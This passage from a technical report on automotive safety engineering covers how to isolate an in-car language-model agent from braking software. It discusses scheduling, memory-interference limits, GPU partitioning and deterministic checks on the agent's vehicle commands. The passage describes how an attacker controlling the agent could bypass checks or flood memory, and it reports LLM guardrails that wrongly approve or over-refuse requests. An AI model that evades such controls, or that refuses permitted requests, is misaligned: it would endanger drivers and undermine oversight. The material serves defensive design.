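The carmaker could also give braking the higher priority. Braking would then finish within 9 ms in every case, but the sound task could take 7 ms even in normal operation and lose some of the driver's speech. No safety requirement depends on the agent, so this loss is acceptable and the simpler design is easier to defend. The two-estimate model is more useful when the less critical tasks have deadlines that matter.

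### When the dropped work matters

In that case, however, dropping those tasks can also be dangerous, and Burns and Baruah report that systems engineers objected to it. Burns and Davis explain why the objection is particularly strong for cars. Under ISO 26262, a function can have a low ASIL because the dangerous situation is unlikely, even if the consequences would be severe. Designers can also build a high-ASIL function from several lower-ASIL parts that back each other up, and dropping one of these parts removes the backup.

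West rates brake lights ASIL B and antilock brakes ASIL D in *Challenges and Experiences Building a Software-Defined Vehicle Management System*. If software for both ran on one core, an overrun in the braking software could make the scheduler turn off the brake lights as the car slowed down.

A carmaker cannot rely only on the reply that the switch should never happen. Burns and Davis describe the switch as mainly a theoretical possibility that engineers use to prove that critical tasks meet their deadlines, but they accept that real switches may occur in less critical applications, including cars.

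Other researchers changed what happens after an overrun. Burns and Baruah describe ways to keep the less critical tasks running with a lower priority, a smaller budget or a longer interval between runs, and to restore normal service once the core is idle. Burns and Davis also describe schemes that rank tasks by importance, separately from their criticality, and drop the least important first. In the example car, the scheduler could drop the agent first and update the map less often, without changing how the brake-light task runs.

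Other proposals make the reaction to an overrun smaller. *Resource Efficient Isolation Mechanisms in Mixed-Criticality Scheduling* (2020) argues that penalizing every less critical task is unreasonable, because one critical task's overrun rarely means that all the others will overrun too. In *Utilization-Based Scheduling of Flexible Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Tasks* (2017), only the overrunning task changes mode, and the scheduler reduces service to less critical tasks just enough to compensate. Burns, Davis and colleagues, in *Robust Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2018), propose tolerating occasional overruns and reducing service only when errors are more severe.

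These replies largely answer the objection in theory, but a carmaker may have to build the mechanism itself. None of the ten scheduling methods that Mignerey and colleagues examined can label a task as critical or switch modes after an overrun. *Enabling Mixed criticality applications for the Versal AI-Engines* (2026) extends the two-estimate model beyond ordinary cores to an AI accelerator.

### Timing monitors and watchdogs

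Even with a sound schedule, the braking function may hang or run late for a reason nobody foresaw. Monitors detect this while the car is running.

AUTOSAR's operating system can limit how long a task runs, how long it holds a lock or blocks interrupts, and how soon it can start again. Engineers need these quantities to calculate response times, so the limits keep the calculation valid. The operating system enforces these limits rather than just waiting for a missed deadline, because the task that misses a deadline may have been delayed by another task.

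A separate program, the watchdog manager, checks that tasks make progress. Each task reports to it at certain checkpoints in the task's code. The manager can count the reports in a given period or measure the time between two checkpoints. It measures that time only when the second report arrives, so it needs the count to detect a task that stops between checkpoints. If the braking function should report five times every 100 ms, the manager can detect a stall within about 100 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

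The manager may then tell the task to recover or let a hardware watchdog, a timer circuit that forces a reset unless software keeps signalling to it, reset the chip. On a shared chip, a reset also interrupts braking, so it is a poor response to a fault in the agent. According to AUTOSAR's 2024 release notes, the standard no longer includes restarting a single partition. But a hypervisor that can restart only the agent's virtual machine would let the carmaker reserve the full reset for failures in the safety software.

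### Interrupts that take time

A device can interrupt the running program when it needs attention, for example when a network message arrives. Krodel warns that the running partition loses the time spent handling the interrupt, even if the message is for another partition. If fifty messages for the agent arrived during the braking window and each took 20 microseconds to handle, they would use 1 ms, a quarter of the window, even though the agent never ran.

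ARINC 653 recommends that software check devices at planned times (polling) instead of relying on interrupts. Each partition can then check its devices during its own window, but responses are slower. If a design uses interrupts, engineers have to limit how often the interrupts arrive and include them in the worst-case calculation.

West, a Boston University professor and chief software architect at the carmaker Drako Motors, describes a way to budget processor time for interrupts. Linux charges the time spent handling an interrupt to whichever task was running, which can make that task miss its deadline. West's Quest operating system immediately does only the most urgent part of the handling. The rest gets its own budget and a priority that depends on the task waiting for the device. A flood of messages for the agent would then mostly use up time set aside for the agent. In AUTOSAR, some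 interrupts run outside the operating system, so its monitoring cannot limit them. An assessor should ask for a list of these interrupts and check that the agent cannot trigger any.

### Giving each partition its own cores

The carmaker can also reserve whole cores for each partition, so the agent never competes with braking for processor time. Mignerey and colleagues found this option in three of the four hypervisors they studied. Reserving cores requires no scheduling decisions while the car is running, which leaves less code to check.

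The arrangements compare as follows for the example braking function. In the last two rows, each reading starts the function directly.

| Arrangement | Reading handled within | Share of the core set aside for braking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms window every 20 ms | 24 ms | 20% |
| 4 ms window every 10 ms | 14 ms | 40% |
| Priority above the agent, below the wheel-speed task | 5 ms | None, but braking uses up to 20% |
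| Its own core | 4 ms | 100% |

If braking had its own core, that core would be idle at least 80% of the time, and the agent could not use the idle time. The carmaker can reduce this waste by putting several safety functions on the same core and scheduling them with priorities and budgets. West's design for Drako similarly runs Quest on some cores and Linux or Android on others. Reserving cores for safety functions is probably the best choice when the chip has enough cores, because an assessor then only has to analyze how the safety functions share time with one another.

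Dedicated cores still share memory with the rest of the chip. Vattes, Mostafaei and Meratnia conclude in *A Survey of Timing Variability in Microservice-Based Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) that scheduling cannot fully remove the timing variation caused by competition for shared resources. Mignerey and colleagues excluded such effects from their comparison, and the calculations for the example car do too.

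All these calculations assume that the braking function's worst-case execution time stays at 4 ms whatever the other cores are doing. If the agent's memory traffic on another core raised it to 6 ms, the response time in the priority example would rise from 5 to 8 ms, even if the scheduler worked correctly.

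## Limiting contention for memory, caches and accelerators

Even on its own core, the braking function has to wait when it needs data that isn't in the core's cache and must come from main memory. The wait depends on how much data the rest of the chip is moving. Engineers call any shared resource through which one partition can delay another an interference channel. Memory is the most important one in a car with an onboard language model, and shared caches and accelerators are others.

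### How a language model slows other cores

A language model's weights (its learned parameters) are far too large for any cache, so the accelerator must reread them from memory for every token. This traffic competes with incoming sensor data and can make control software miss its deadlines, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models in robots and other devices.

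*Ripple* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) measured the effect on a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer for AI developers. Its 20 processor cores and graphics processor (GPU) share 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 273 gigabytes a second, the same as Thor's. The DGX Spark is not an automotive product, so the exact figures may not hold for a car, but the memory is shared in the same basic way.

The cores ran four typical robot tasks: mapping nearby obstacles, matching points in laser scans, estimating distances from two camera images and searching stored records. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long while a language model generated text on the GPU. In the same test on a server whose H200 GPU has separate memory, the tasks did not slow down.

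Further tests confirmed that memory was the cause. The average wait for a piece of data rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds when the GPU was also reading from memory. A program that only did arithmetic did not slow down. Another program read 30 gigabytes a second when run alone, but only 6.6 when run alongside an 8-billion-parameter language model.

The GPU gets most of the memory bandwidth because it can have thousands of requests waiting at once, while a CPU core can have only a few. Restricting the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 multiprocessors (groups of computing units) had very little effect on the other tasks. Cutting the GPU's clock speed by about half shortened their typical running time by only 7 percent but halved the rate of text generation.

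In the illustrative car, a slowdown of 1.7 to 2.5 times would raise the braking function's execution time from 4 ms to between 6.8 and 10 ms. Under the fixed schedule, with one 4 ms window every 20 ms, the function would need two or three windows and could finish as late as 42 ms after it started. On its own core, it would still finish within the 20 ms period, but it would use up to half of the core's time instead of a fifth, leaving less for other safety functions.

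The agent's average memory traffic also understates the problem, because the accelerator reads in bursts. At 20 tokens a second, the example model reads an average of 80 gigabytes a second, but the 8-billion-parameter model in Zhang and Ma's tests read 205 to 220 gigabytes a second while producing a token. At that rate, the example model would read its 4 gigabytes in about 19 ms and then pause for 31 ms, so one burst could last almost an entire braking period.

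### Ripple's data budgets

Zhang and Ma's remedy is Ripple, a scheduler that controls when the GPU can run. The DGX Spark has no counters for the memory bandwidth each part of the chip uses and no setting to limit it, so Ripple relies on how much data each layer of a model reads and when each task on the cores finishes, both of which software can determine.

1. Ripple divides the work for each token into units, usually one layer of the model each. A layer of the 8-billion-parameter model reads about 0.39 gigabytes. The GPU can pause between units.
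2. For each task on the cores, Ripple estimates the running time as T = a + κC. Here a is the time without GPU traffic, C is the amount of data the GPU reads during the task, and κ is the delay per gigabyte. Ripple updates a and κ each time the task finishes.
3. It converts the time left before the task's deadline D into a data allowance, A = (D − a) / κ, using cautious estimates of a and κ. It releases the allowance gradually while the task runs.
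4. Before the GPU starts more work, Ripple finds the smallest remaining budget among the active tasks. It admits as many units as fit and subtracts their data from every active task's budget.

Suppose the braking function has to finish within 8 ms, needs at most 5 ms without GPU traffic, and takes 2 ms longer for each gigabyte the GPU reads. The GPU can then read up to (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5 gigabytes while the function runs, enough for three of those layers but not a fourth.

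Zhang and Ma tested four combinations of robot tasks and AI models. Most robot tasks ran ten times a second, and a drone-control task ran fifty times a second. One model generated text continuously, and another interpreted images to its own deadlines. They set most robot-task deadlines at 1.1 to 2 times the task's 99th-percentile completion time while the GPU was idle. Ripple was meant to keep every robot task from missing more than 2 percent of its deadlines.

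The table shows the miss rate of the worst-affected robot task in one combination.

| Method | Misses at 1.1× | Misses at 1.5× | Misses at 2× | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No management | 100% | 99.7% | 17.3% | 9.6 |
| Pause both models while a robot task runs | 98.9% | 84.2% | 1.1% | 8.0 |
| Pause them after a set amount of shared running time | 99.98% | 84.1% | 1.3% | 8.2 |
| Sereno, built for phones, in its stricter setting | 85.5% | 67.0% | 4.6% | 7.3 |
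| SiGAMMA, which blocks GPU work with a dummy program | 99.98% | 21.5% | 0.02% | 6.2 |
| Ripple | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 4.1, 7.0 and 8.4 |

Ripple was the only method to meet every target in all four combinations, and its highest miss rate was 1.05 percent. In two one-hour runs, no task missed more than 1.1 percent of its deadlines in any 100-second period. Ripple slowed text generation when deadlines were tight.

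Pausing the models failed badly because the ordinary pause command takes effect only when the model finishes its current pass, which took about 70 ms for a text token and 285 ms for an image. Many of the robot tasks had deadlines of 45 to 70 ms, so the pause often came too late. In the example car, three braking periods would pass before a pause with a 70 ms delay took effect.

Ripple is too weak for emergency braking as it stands. Its target applies over 100 seconds, in which the braking function runs 5,000 times. A 2 percent limit would allow 100 misses, which could all occur in a row. The car would then go two seconds without a timely braking decision, travelling 56 metres at 100 km/h. Zhang and Ma describe their work as a proof of concept for tasks that can tolerate some misses.

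Ripple also controls only the GPU work it schedules. When the researchers added a three-second data copy outside its control, each robot task missed 3.2 to 3.7 percent of its deadlines over the whole test. An attacker who controlled the agent's Linux could deliberately create the same kind of traffic. In the example car, a scheduler like Ripple would therefore belong in the separate accelerator service, where the agent cannot bypass it.

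Tasks miss more deadlines under EdgePace, a similar system. In *EDGEPACE*, Mei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested it on a phone and three NVIDIA Jetson computers (including the Jetson Thor), which are intended for robots and similar devices. EdgePace cut missed deadlines by 24.1 to 96.1 percent and kept 64.9 to 98.5 percent of the text-generation speed. On the smallest Jetson, a task that processed four camera streams still missed 7.7 percent of its deadlines, down from 18.3 percent.

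EdgePace also lets the language model continue when its answer would otherwise arrive too late to be useful, even if the camera task is at high risk of missing its deadline. That rule makes sense for a robot whose next action depends on the answer. In a car, it would give the agent's reply priority over braking, so a carmaker would have to remove it.

### When a shared cache stops responding

Cores often share a large cache as well as the main memory, so the agent's programs can displace the braking function's data from the cache even when they run on a different core. Cache partitioning prevents this by reserving part of the cache for each core or partition.

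A core can be unable to reach data that is still in its own part of a partitioned cache. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) gave a test task its own core while programs on the other cores wrote heavily to memory. They tested five types of processor cluster on four small, inexpensive computer boards. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the task took up to 346 times as long as when it ran alone. Partitioning the cache cut the share of the task's requests that missed the cache from 20.25 to 0.32 percent, but made little difference to the delay.

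The reason was a small buffer inside the cache. When the cache needs space, it moves changed data into this "writeback buffer", where it waits to go to memory. If the buffer fills up, the cache stops accepting requests, even for data it already holds, and every core that uses the cache has to wait. Partitioning divides the cache's storage but not the buffer. In a simulation, a larger buffer shortened the delays. Prefetching, in which the hardware loads data before a program requests it, made them longer.

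More realistic programs also slowed down. Some image-processing programs took up to 81 times as long on the Raspberry Pi 3, and cache partitioning made seven of the eight programs tested even slower.

A 346-fold slowdown would stretch the braking function's 4 ms to 1.4 seconds. There is no reason to expect that figure on a car's chip, since results varied widely even among the small boards, and an older Raspberry Pi showed no significant slowdown. Text generation consists mostly of reads, whereas writes caused the worst delays on the Raspberry Pi 3. But an agent that writes and runs its own code can produce heavy writes by accident, and an attacker could do so on purpose. An assessor should find out which internal buffers the partitions share, because they may still share some even when the cache is partitioned.

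### Budgets for memory traffic

Bechtel and Yun fixed the problem by extending MemGuard, an addition to Linux that limits how much memory traffic each core can cause. Each core has a budget for a short period, such as 1 ms, and a hardware counter records the core's cache misses. If the core uses up its budget before the period ends, MemGuard throttles it until the next period starts.

The original MemGuard applied one limit to all cache misses, so a limit low enough to stop harmful writes would also have slowed programs that only read. Bechtel and Yun added a separate limit for writes. When they limited writes to 100 megabytes a second on each interfering core, the test task took only 1.34 times as long as it did alone. At 50 megabytes a second, it took 1.2 times as long. Most ordinary programs kept nearly all of their speed under these limits because they rarely wrote that much.

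MemGuard limits memory traffic from processor cores, but an agent's model usually runs on an accelerator. Zhang and Ma list regulation by the operating system among the methods that cannot detect GPU traffic on the DGX Spark. A MemGuard-style limit is still useful for the agent's ordinary programs and any code it writes, but it would not restrict the memory traffic the accelerator produces when the model generates text.

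Hardware can limit contention by controlling traffic where each device connects to the chip's internal network. *AXI-REALM* (Benz, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source design that puts a small regulator at each of these points. The regulator splits long transfers into short ones so that a core's brief request doesn't wait behind a large block of data. It holds back a write until all the data is ready, which stops a slow device from blocking the network. It also gives the device a data allowance for each period and disconnects it when the allowance runs out.

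In a test with a critical program and competing traffic, splitting the transfers cut the critical program's memory access time from 266 clock cycles to 11. The program then ran at 68.2 percent of its undisturbed speed. Also giving it a larger share of the bandwidth raised this to more than 95 percent. The regulators took up less than 2 percent of the chip's area. As with processor budgets, the guarantee holds only if the budgets add up to no more than the network and memory can deliver.

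Several of the same researchers built a chip with this kind of regulator, which they describe in *A Reliable, Time-Predictable Heterogeneous SoC for AI-Enhanced Mixed-Criticality Edge Applications* (Garofalo, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2025). They ran a critical task while another part of the chip copied data from the same memory. The table applies their results to a task that takes 4 ms when nothing disturbs it.

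| Protection | Measured result | A 4 ms task would take |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 times the undisturbed time | 900 ms |
| Traffic regulation | 44.4 times shorter than with no protection | About 20 ms |
| Traffic regulation and more than half of the shared cache | 75% of undisturbed speed | About 5.3 ms |

With traffic regulation alone, the task still took about five times as long as it did undisturbed. In a second test, two accelerators shared a small on-chip memory, and the critical one slowed by a factor of 12.2. Regulation restored 95 percent of its speed. Both accelerators ran at full speed when each had a private path to its own part of that memory.

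The chip is much smaller than a car's central computer. It uses about 1.2 watts and has 1 megabyte of this shared memory. The test also didn't include a large language model. A 4-gigabyte model couldn't fit in such a memory, but the braking function's program and data might. If a car's chip has private memory of this kind, using it for the braking function would remove most of the contention without slowing the agent.

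Arm designed MPAM (Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring) for commercial chips. It labels memory requests with a partition number, and caches and memory controllers that support MPAM can measure or limit each partition's use of them. This protection may be inactive on a computer with an Arm processor. On the DGX Spark, Linux included the necessary driver, but Zhang and Ma found that the computer's built-in software did not enable MPAM. A carmaker needs to confirm that MPAM works on the finished computer and that it also limits the accelerator's use of memory and caches.

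### What a bandwidth limit costs the agent

A limit on memory bandwidth sets the agent's top speed:

tokens per second = bandwidth limit / data read per token

The 8-billion-parameter model that Zhang and Ma tested stores each parameter in 16 bits and reads 15.2 gigabytes per token. Under a limit of 50 gigabytes a second, it could produce about 3.3 tokens a second. The example car's model has the same number of parameters but stores them in 4 bits each, so it reads only 4 gigabytes per token.

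| Bandwidth limit | Tokens per second at 15.2 GB each | Tokens per second at 4 GB each | 40-token reply at 4 GB per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB/s | 1.3 | 5 | 8 s |
| 50 GB/s | 3.3 | 12.5 | 3.2 s |
| 80 GB/s | 5.3 | 20 | 2 s |

With the weights stored in fewer bits, a memory bandwidth limit slows the model much less, but the limit is still needed. Without it, the accelerator would still read memory at close to full speed while generating each token, though for less time.

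Long inputs add to the delay because the model has to process them before it can answer. Zhang and Ma report that their 8-billion-parameter model read 18.9 times the size of its weights from memory to process an input of 16,384 tokens. That is roughly 290 gigabytes, so under a limit of 50 gigabytes per second, a driver who asked about a long web page would wait almost six seconds for the first word.

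The period over which the hardware enforces the limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the limit applied over a whole second, the accelerator could read its 50-gigabyte allowance at full speed in about a quarter of a second, disturbing almost 12 consecutive braking periods. With a period of 1 ms, it could read only 50 megabytes at a time, and each burst would end within about a quarter of a millisecond.

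The carmaker should choose the limit by measuring the braking function, because only part of the bandwidth taken from the agent becomes available to the cores. In Zhang and Ma's tests, programs on the cores gained 0.40 to 0.57 gigabytes a second for each gigabyte a second taken from the GPU.

### Dividing the accelerator

In the example car, the agent and obstacle recognition both use the accelerator, so they compete for its computing units as well as memory. NVIDIA offers two main ways to divide a GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) creates separate hardware slices, and on large server GPUs each slice also has its own part of the memory. Green contexts are a software feature that restricts a program to certain multiprocessors but leaves memory shared.

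Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) compared the two in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*. They first found the highest rate at which each of six image-recognition models could run without producing late results. They then ran one copy of a model at that rate while gradually increasing the load from a second copy.

MIG worked best on the A100, a server GPU. Almost no results were late with a medium-sized model, but some were late with a larger model under heavy load, so the isolation was not complete. Green contexts isolated the models almost as well as MIG on the more powerful of two Jetson Orin computers, but poorly on the smaller one, where the two models together appeared to reach the computer's power limit and the GPU slowed down.

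The good result for green contexts may not hold for an agent. Martín and colleagues describe the larger image models as limited mainly by computation, while text generation is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, which green contexts do not divide. When Zhang and Ma used green contexts to restrict a language model to 8 multiprocessors, tasks on the cores gained little.

Thor is the obvious candidate for hardware slices in a car. When NVIDIA announced the automotive version, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that its MIG support would isolate infotainment from driver assistance and let time-critical processes run without interruption. In a blog post, NVIDIA promised the same isolation, but neither source included measurements.

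The August 2025 documentation for DriveOS 7.0, the system software for automotive Thor, described more limited controls. NVIDIA (2025) listed high, medium and low priorities for GPU tasks, but only within a single virtual machine, so they would not settle a conflict between the agent and obstacle recognition if the two ran in separate ones. The feature list also included a way to measure memory bandwidth, but did not mention MIG slices or bandwidth limits. NVIDIA has since released DriveOS 7.2.5, so a carmaker should check the documentation for the exact version it will use.

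NVIDIA does document slices for the Jetson Thor, the version for robots. According to NVIDIA, the JetPack 7.2 software added MIG for "deterministic multiworkload execution". A user reports in the NVIDIA forum post *Jetson Thor MIG support* that the division is fixed, with 12 multiprocessors in one slice and 8 in the other.

NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)*, the setup guide for the Jetson Thor, says that MIG provides "hardware-level isolation", but its table lists 0.00 gigabytes of memory for every GPU slice. This is probably because the GPU shares the chip's memory and has none of its own. The guide describes no division of memory bandwidth between slices. Slices could therefore stop the agent from occupying the whole GPU while obstacle recognition waits, but there is no evidence that they would stop the agent's memory traffic from slowing obstacle recognition or the braking function.

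### Measuring interference

A carmaker can measure how much the agent delays the braking function in four steps:

1. Run the braking function alone with its most demanding inputs, and record the longest time it takes.
2. Run it beside the real agent, using long inputs and long answers.
3. Replace the agent with test programs that load one shared resource at a time, including memory reads, memory writes, the shared cache and the accelerator. Then combine them.
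4. Turn on the planned limits and repeat the tests, with the test programs trying to exceed those limits.

The slowdown in each later test is its longest time divided by the longest time in the first test. The longest time matters more than the average because one late braking decision can cause harm.

Average bandwidth is also a poor predictor of missed deadlines. In one of Mei and colleagues' tests, an alarm set at 28 gigabytes a second caught only 45 percent of the camera task's missed deadlines, and 94 percent of its warnings were false. Averaging hid short bursts. EdgePace's monitor instead counts the camera task's cache misses and the time its cores spend waiting for memory. It caught 84 percent of the missed deadlines, and 8.7 percent of its warnings were false.

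Even a careful stress test can miss the worst case. When Bechtel and Yun loaded the Raspberry Pi 3 with memory reads, their test task hardly slowed, but memory writes produced the 346-fold slowdown. Testing only reads would have led them to judge the board safe. Engineers can test only the kinds of load that somebody has thought of, and a different buffer may fill up on the next chip.

Repeating a test many times gives only limited assurance that results will arrive on time. Martín and colleagues accepted a running rate after three batches of 1,000 results with none late. If those 3,000 results were independent, they would give 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 results would be late. For a function that runs 50 times a second, that could still mean one late result about every 20 seconds. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble the test, and an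 attacker can deliberately create different ones.

An upper bound needs a calculation based on how the hardware works:

longest running time = time without interference + n × w

Here n is the largest number of times the function waits for memory in one run, and w is the longest extra wait other traffic can cause each time. Suppose the braking function waits for memory 20,000 times per run. Zhang and Ma measured an average extra wait of 158 nanoseconds under GPU traffic, which would add 3.2 ms and bring the total to 7.2 ms. That is only an estimate, because some waits will be longer than average. If the hardware guaranteed that no extra wait exceeded 50 nanoseconds, the function would always finish within 5 ms.

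To determine w, engineers need to know how the chip orders memory requests and how large its buffers are. Zhang and Ma had to infer from measurements how the DGX Spark divides its bandwidth. A carmaker that buys a commercial chip should require this information in the purchase contract, because it may be impossible to obtain later.

Without a guaranteed value for w, the carmaker could stop the accelerator before each braking run. Even with EdgePace's small units of work, the GPU could take 3.2 to 4.2 ms to finish what it had already started, and 1 percent of pauses took longer. Allowing 5 ms for the pause and 4 ms for braking would take 9 of every 20 ms from the agent, and from obstacle recognition if it used the same accelerator. Those pause times are also measured, not guaranteed, so the hardware would need a way to cut off the accelerator's memory access at a fixed time. If the chip cannot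 do that either, the braking function needs memory that the agent's accelerator cannot use, on a safety island or a separate chip.

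## Checking the commands an agent sends to the vehicle

Even when memory and processor time are perfectly separated, the carmaker deliberately leaves the agent one way to affect the rest of the car. An agent that can't ask the car to do anything is of little use, so the messaging partition in the illustrative car reads the agent's requests and passes them on. A request can be dangerous even when the partition handles it exactly as designed.

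Caixin's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) describes a crash in China on 25 February 2026. The driver of a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric SUV, asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading lights while on a highway at night. The car turned off its headlights and soon hit a barrier. According to City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026), the assistant interpreted the command as applying to all the lights, and the driver could not turn the headlights back on by voice.

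In this crash, the assistant had permission to switch off the headlights and did so. No partition failed. It is unclear whether the assistant ran on a large language model, but an agent with the same permission could make the same mistake.

Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that Zeekr cars and the Deepal S05 also switched off their headlights while moving when a driver asked for all lights off. Tesla's cars told the driver to park first, and Xiaomi's had to be in Park. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) adds that most cars blocked commands that named the headlights, but some let vaguer ones through. Those cars apparently checked the driver's words, but they needed to check whether the command would turn off the headlights in a moving car. Lynk & Co's update makes this check. Drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand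 while the car is moving, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

### One request from speech to actuator

Suppose the driver of the illustrative car is using cruise control at 90 km/h and asks the agent for 110.

1. Speech recognition turns the sound into text. The model chooses a call, "set cruise speed", with the value 110, and the agent's software writes it to the request buffer.
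2. The messaging partition copies the request into its own memory before checking it. The agent can still write to the buffer, so if the partition checked the original, the agent could change 110 to 180 between the check and the action.
3. The messaging partition compares the copy with a fixed list of permitted calls, often called an allowlist. Each entry gives the exact length of the request and the type of value it carries. The partition discards everything else, including overlong requests like those that could overflow the buffer in the Leaf's CAN processor.
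4. The driver-assistance function, which runs on the safety side, tests the request against its own rules for cruise speed.
5. If the request passes, the function changes the set speed.

The fourth step includes checking that the value is in range, say between 30 and 130 km/h, and limiting how fast it can change, for instance to a rise of at most 20 km/h in any ten seconds. Without the rate limit, the agent could raise the value from 90 to 130 km/h in a quick series of small steps, each of which looks reasonable.

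The function then checks the state of the vehicle, such as whether cruise control is on and working. It has to read this from its own inputs, because a faulty agent could send the wrong state in its request. It also has to use the state at the moment it acts, which may have changed since the request was made. *Building an on-device multimodal assistant for automobiles* (Ang, 2025), written for Arm, describes a prototype in which a spoken request took up to five seconds to become a completed call. At 90 km/h, a car travels 125 metres in five seconds.

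The driver must also confirm some requests. The safety side should write the confirmation question from its copy of the request and show it on a part of the display that the agent can't draw over. If the agent wrote the question, it could ask about the radio and use the answer to change the speed. The driver confirms by pressing a button that the safety side reads directly. The press counts only for that request and expires after a few seconds.

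Some conditions have to hold after the action too. If the agent switches off the headlights while the car is parked and the driver then sets off in the dark, the lighting controller should switch them back on.

### Why the final check is ordinary code outside the agent's partition

An attacker who controls the agent's Linux can bypass any check that runs on it, so the final check has to run elsewhere, preferably in the function that carries out the command. If an attacker also takes over the messaging partition, the list of permitted calls no longer helps, but the driver-assistance function still applies its own limits. In the Jeep attack, similar limits in the receiving ECUs restricted what the attackers could do at speed.

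The check should also be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same answer. The example cruise rule depends on whether the value is below, within or above its range, whether the rate is acceptable, whether cruise control is available and whether the driver has confirmed. Engineers can test all 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, along with the values at the edge of each limit, but they have no comparable list of inputs for testing a language model. They can also calculate how long the check's code takes to run and develop that code to the ASIL of the function it protects.

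Deterministic code has a serious limitation too, because it enforces only the rules somebody has written. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a review of research on AI agents, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call restrictions on an agent's actions a strong and verifiable guarantee, but warn that it is hard to anticipate every unsafe action in an open-ended environment. Keeping the list of permitted calls short is therefore itself a safety measure, since it is much easier to write rules that cover twenty calls than rules that cover an agent with access to NIO's 1,600 or more vehicle capabilities.

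The code also can't check whether a request matches what the driver meant. If the driver says 100 and the agent requests 110, only the confirmation step can stop the request, and only if the driver reads the display.

### Language models as guardrails

A guardrail is a component that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs. In Ang's prototype, a "guardrail agent" receives the transcribed speech first and rejects unsafe instructions, such as attempts to override safety-critical controls. A supervisor agent then passes the request to a vehicle-control agent, which calls the software tool. Each agent can use only the tools it needs. The prototype ran on a cloud server with simulated vehicle data, so it does not show how well this works in a car.

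Ang describes the guardrail's checks as rule-based, but it matters more that they examine the driver's words before the other agents have interpreted them. In the Z20, an input guardrail would have approved "Turn off the reading light" because the sentence itself is safe, and the mistake happened after that stage.

A language model could instead judge each request in context. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 202 written scenarios, each giving a command, the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available tools. The model had to choose one of seven decisions: carry out the request, refuse it, ask what the speaker meant, ask for confirmation, leave it to the driver's own controls, start an emergency response, or make no tool call because the car lacked the function.

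The table shows how often each model carried out a request it should have held back, refused one it should have carried out, or correctly left an action to the driver's controls.

| Model | Wrongly carried out | Wrongly refused | Correctly left to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 161 | 17 of 41 | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22 of 161 | 1 of 41 | 7 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 2 of 161 | 2 of 41 | 13 of 20 |
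| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3 of 161 | 0 of 41 | 16 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 161 | 0 of 41 | 17 of 20 |

Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the model in the illustrative car, let through about one in seven of the requests it should have stopped. The smaller Llama made fewer such errors partly because it refused so many requests. It refused all 41 acceptable requests when the researchers replaced their detailed rules with general safety advice.

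Afroze and colleagues determined the correct decisions from the same policy they gave the models, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can apply written rules. It also assumes perfect transcription and reliable information about who is speaking. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o or the two Llamas. But even one error in 80, the rate for the two best models, is far too many for a rule like "never switch off the headlights while moving", which a few lines of code can enforce every time. The researchers similarly called for an independent layer that checks permissions and vehicle state before any function runs.

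The models were much better at recognizing unclear requests and emergencies, which ordinary code can't do. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recognized 19 of the 20 requests that were too unclear to act on, and all three larger models recognized all 16 emergencies. A model that responded with "Which light?" could have prevented the Z20 crash before any rule about headlights was applied.

A carmaker can use both by letting the model refuse a request but never approve one on its own:

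request accepted = code accepts AND model accepts

With this arrangement, a bad model can't let through anything that the code would have stopped, but it can still make the assistant tiresome by blocking legitimate requests. The smaller Llama would block about four in ten of them if it were used as the guardrail.

### Code that checks an agent's plan

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes AgentGuardUtil, a system that uses code to check every action an in-car agent proposes. A language model first translates the carmaker's written policy into rules that a program can apply. One rule in the paper's example requires the car to close any window that is more than 20 percent open when the air conditioning comes on. If the four windows are 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent open and the agent proposes only to start the air conditioning,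 the program returns the two missing commands, which close the first two windows.

The program works out what state the car would be in after the proposed actions and tests that state. This is useful for a safety check because a series of calls can do harm even when each one looks harmless, as Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of ways to isolate agents. In the illustrative car, one request might mute the parking sensors and another might switch off the rear camera. A rule about the resulting state could require either the sensors or the camera to stay on in reverse.

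Another 25 checks cover simpler mistakes, such as an argument that the tool doesn't accept, an identifier the agent invented or a missing "yes" from the driver. On 30 hidden tasks in a public competition, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, the system succeeded in 66.7 percent of single attempts, compared with 60 percent for the organizers' baseline. It succeeded in all three attempts on 16 tasks, only one more than the baseline. It did best on tasks that tested whether the agent admitted what it could not do, for which the code could look up the facts. It did worst on ambiguous requests. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can confirm that the agent asked a question and got a yes, but not whether it should have asked.

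The system also took 19.2 seconds per turn, compared with 3.2 for the baseline. Most of that time probably comes from repeated calls to the language model, since the simple rules should take very little.

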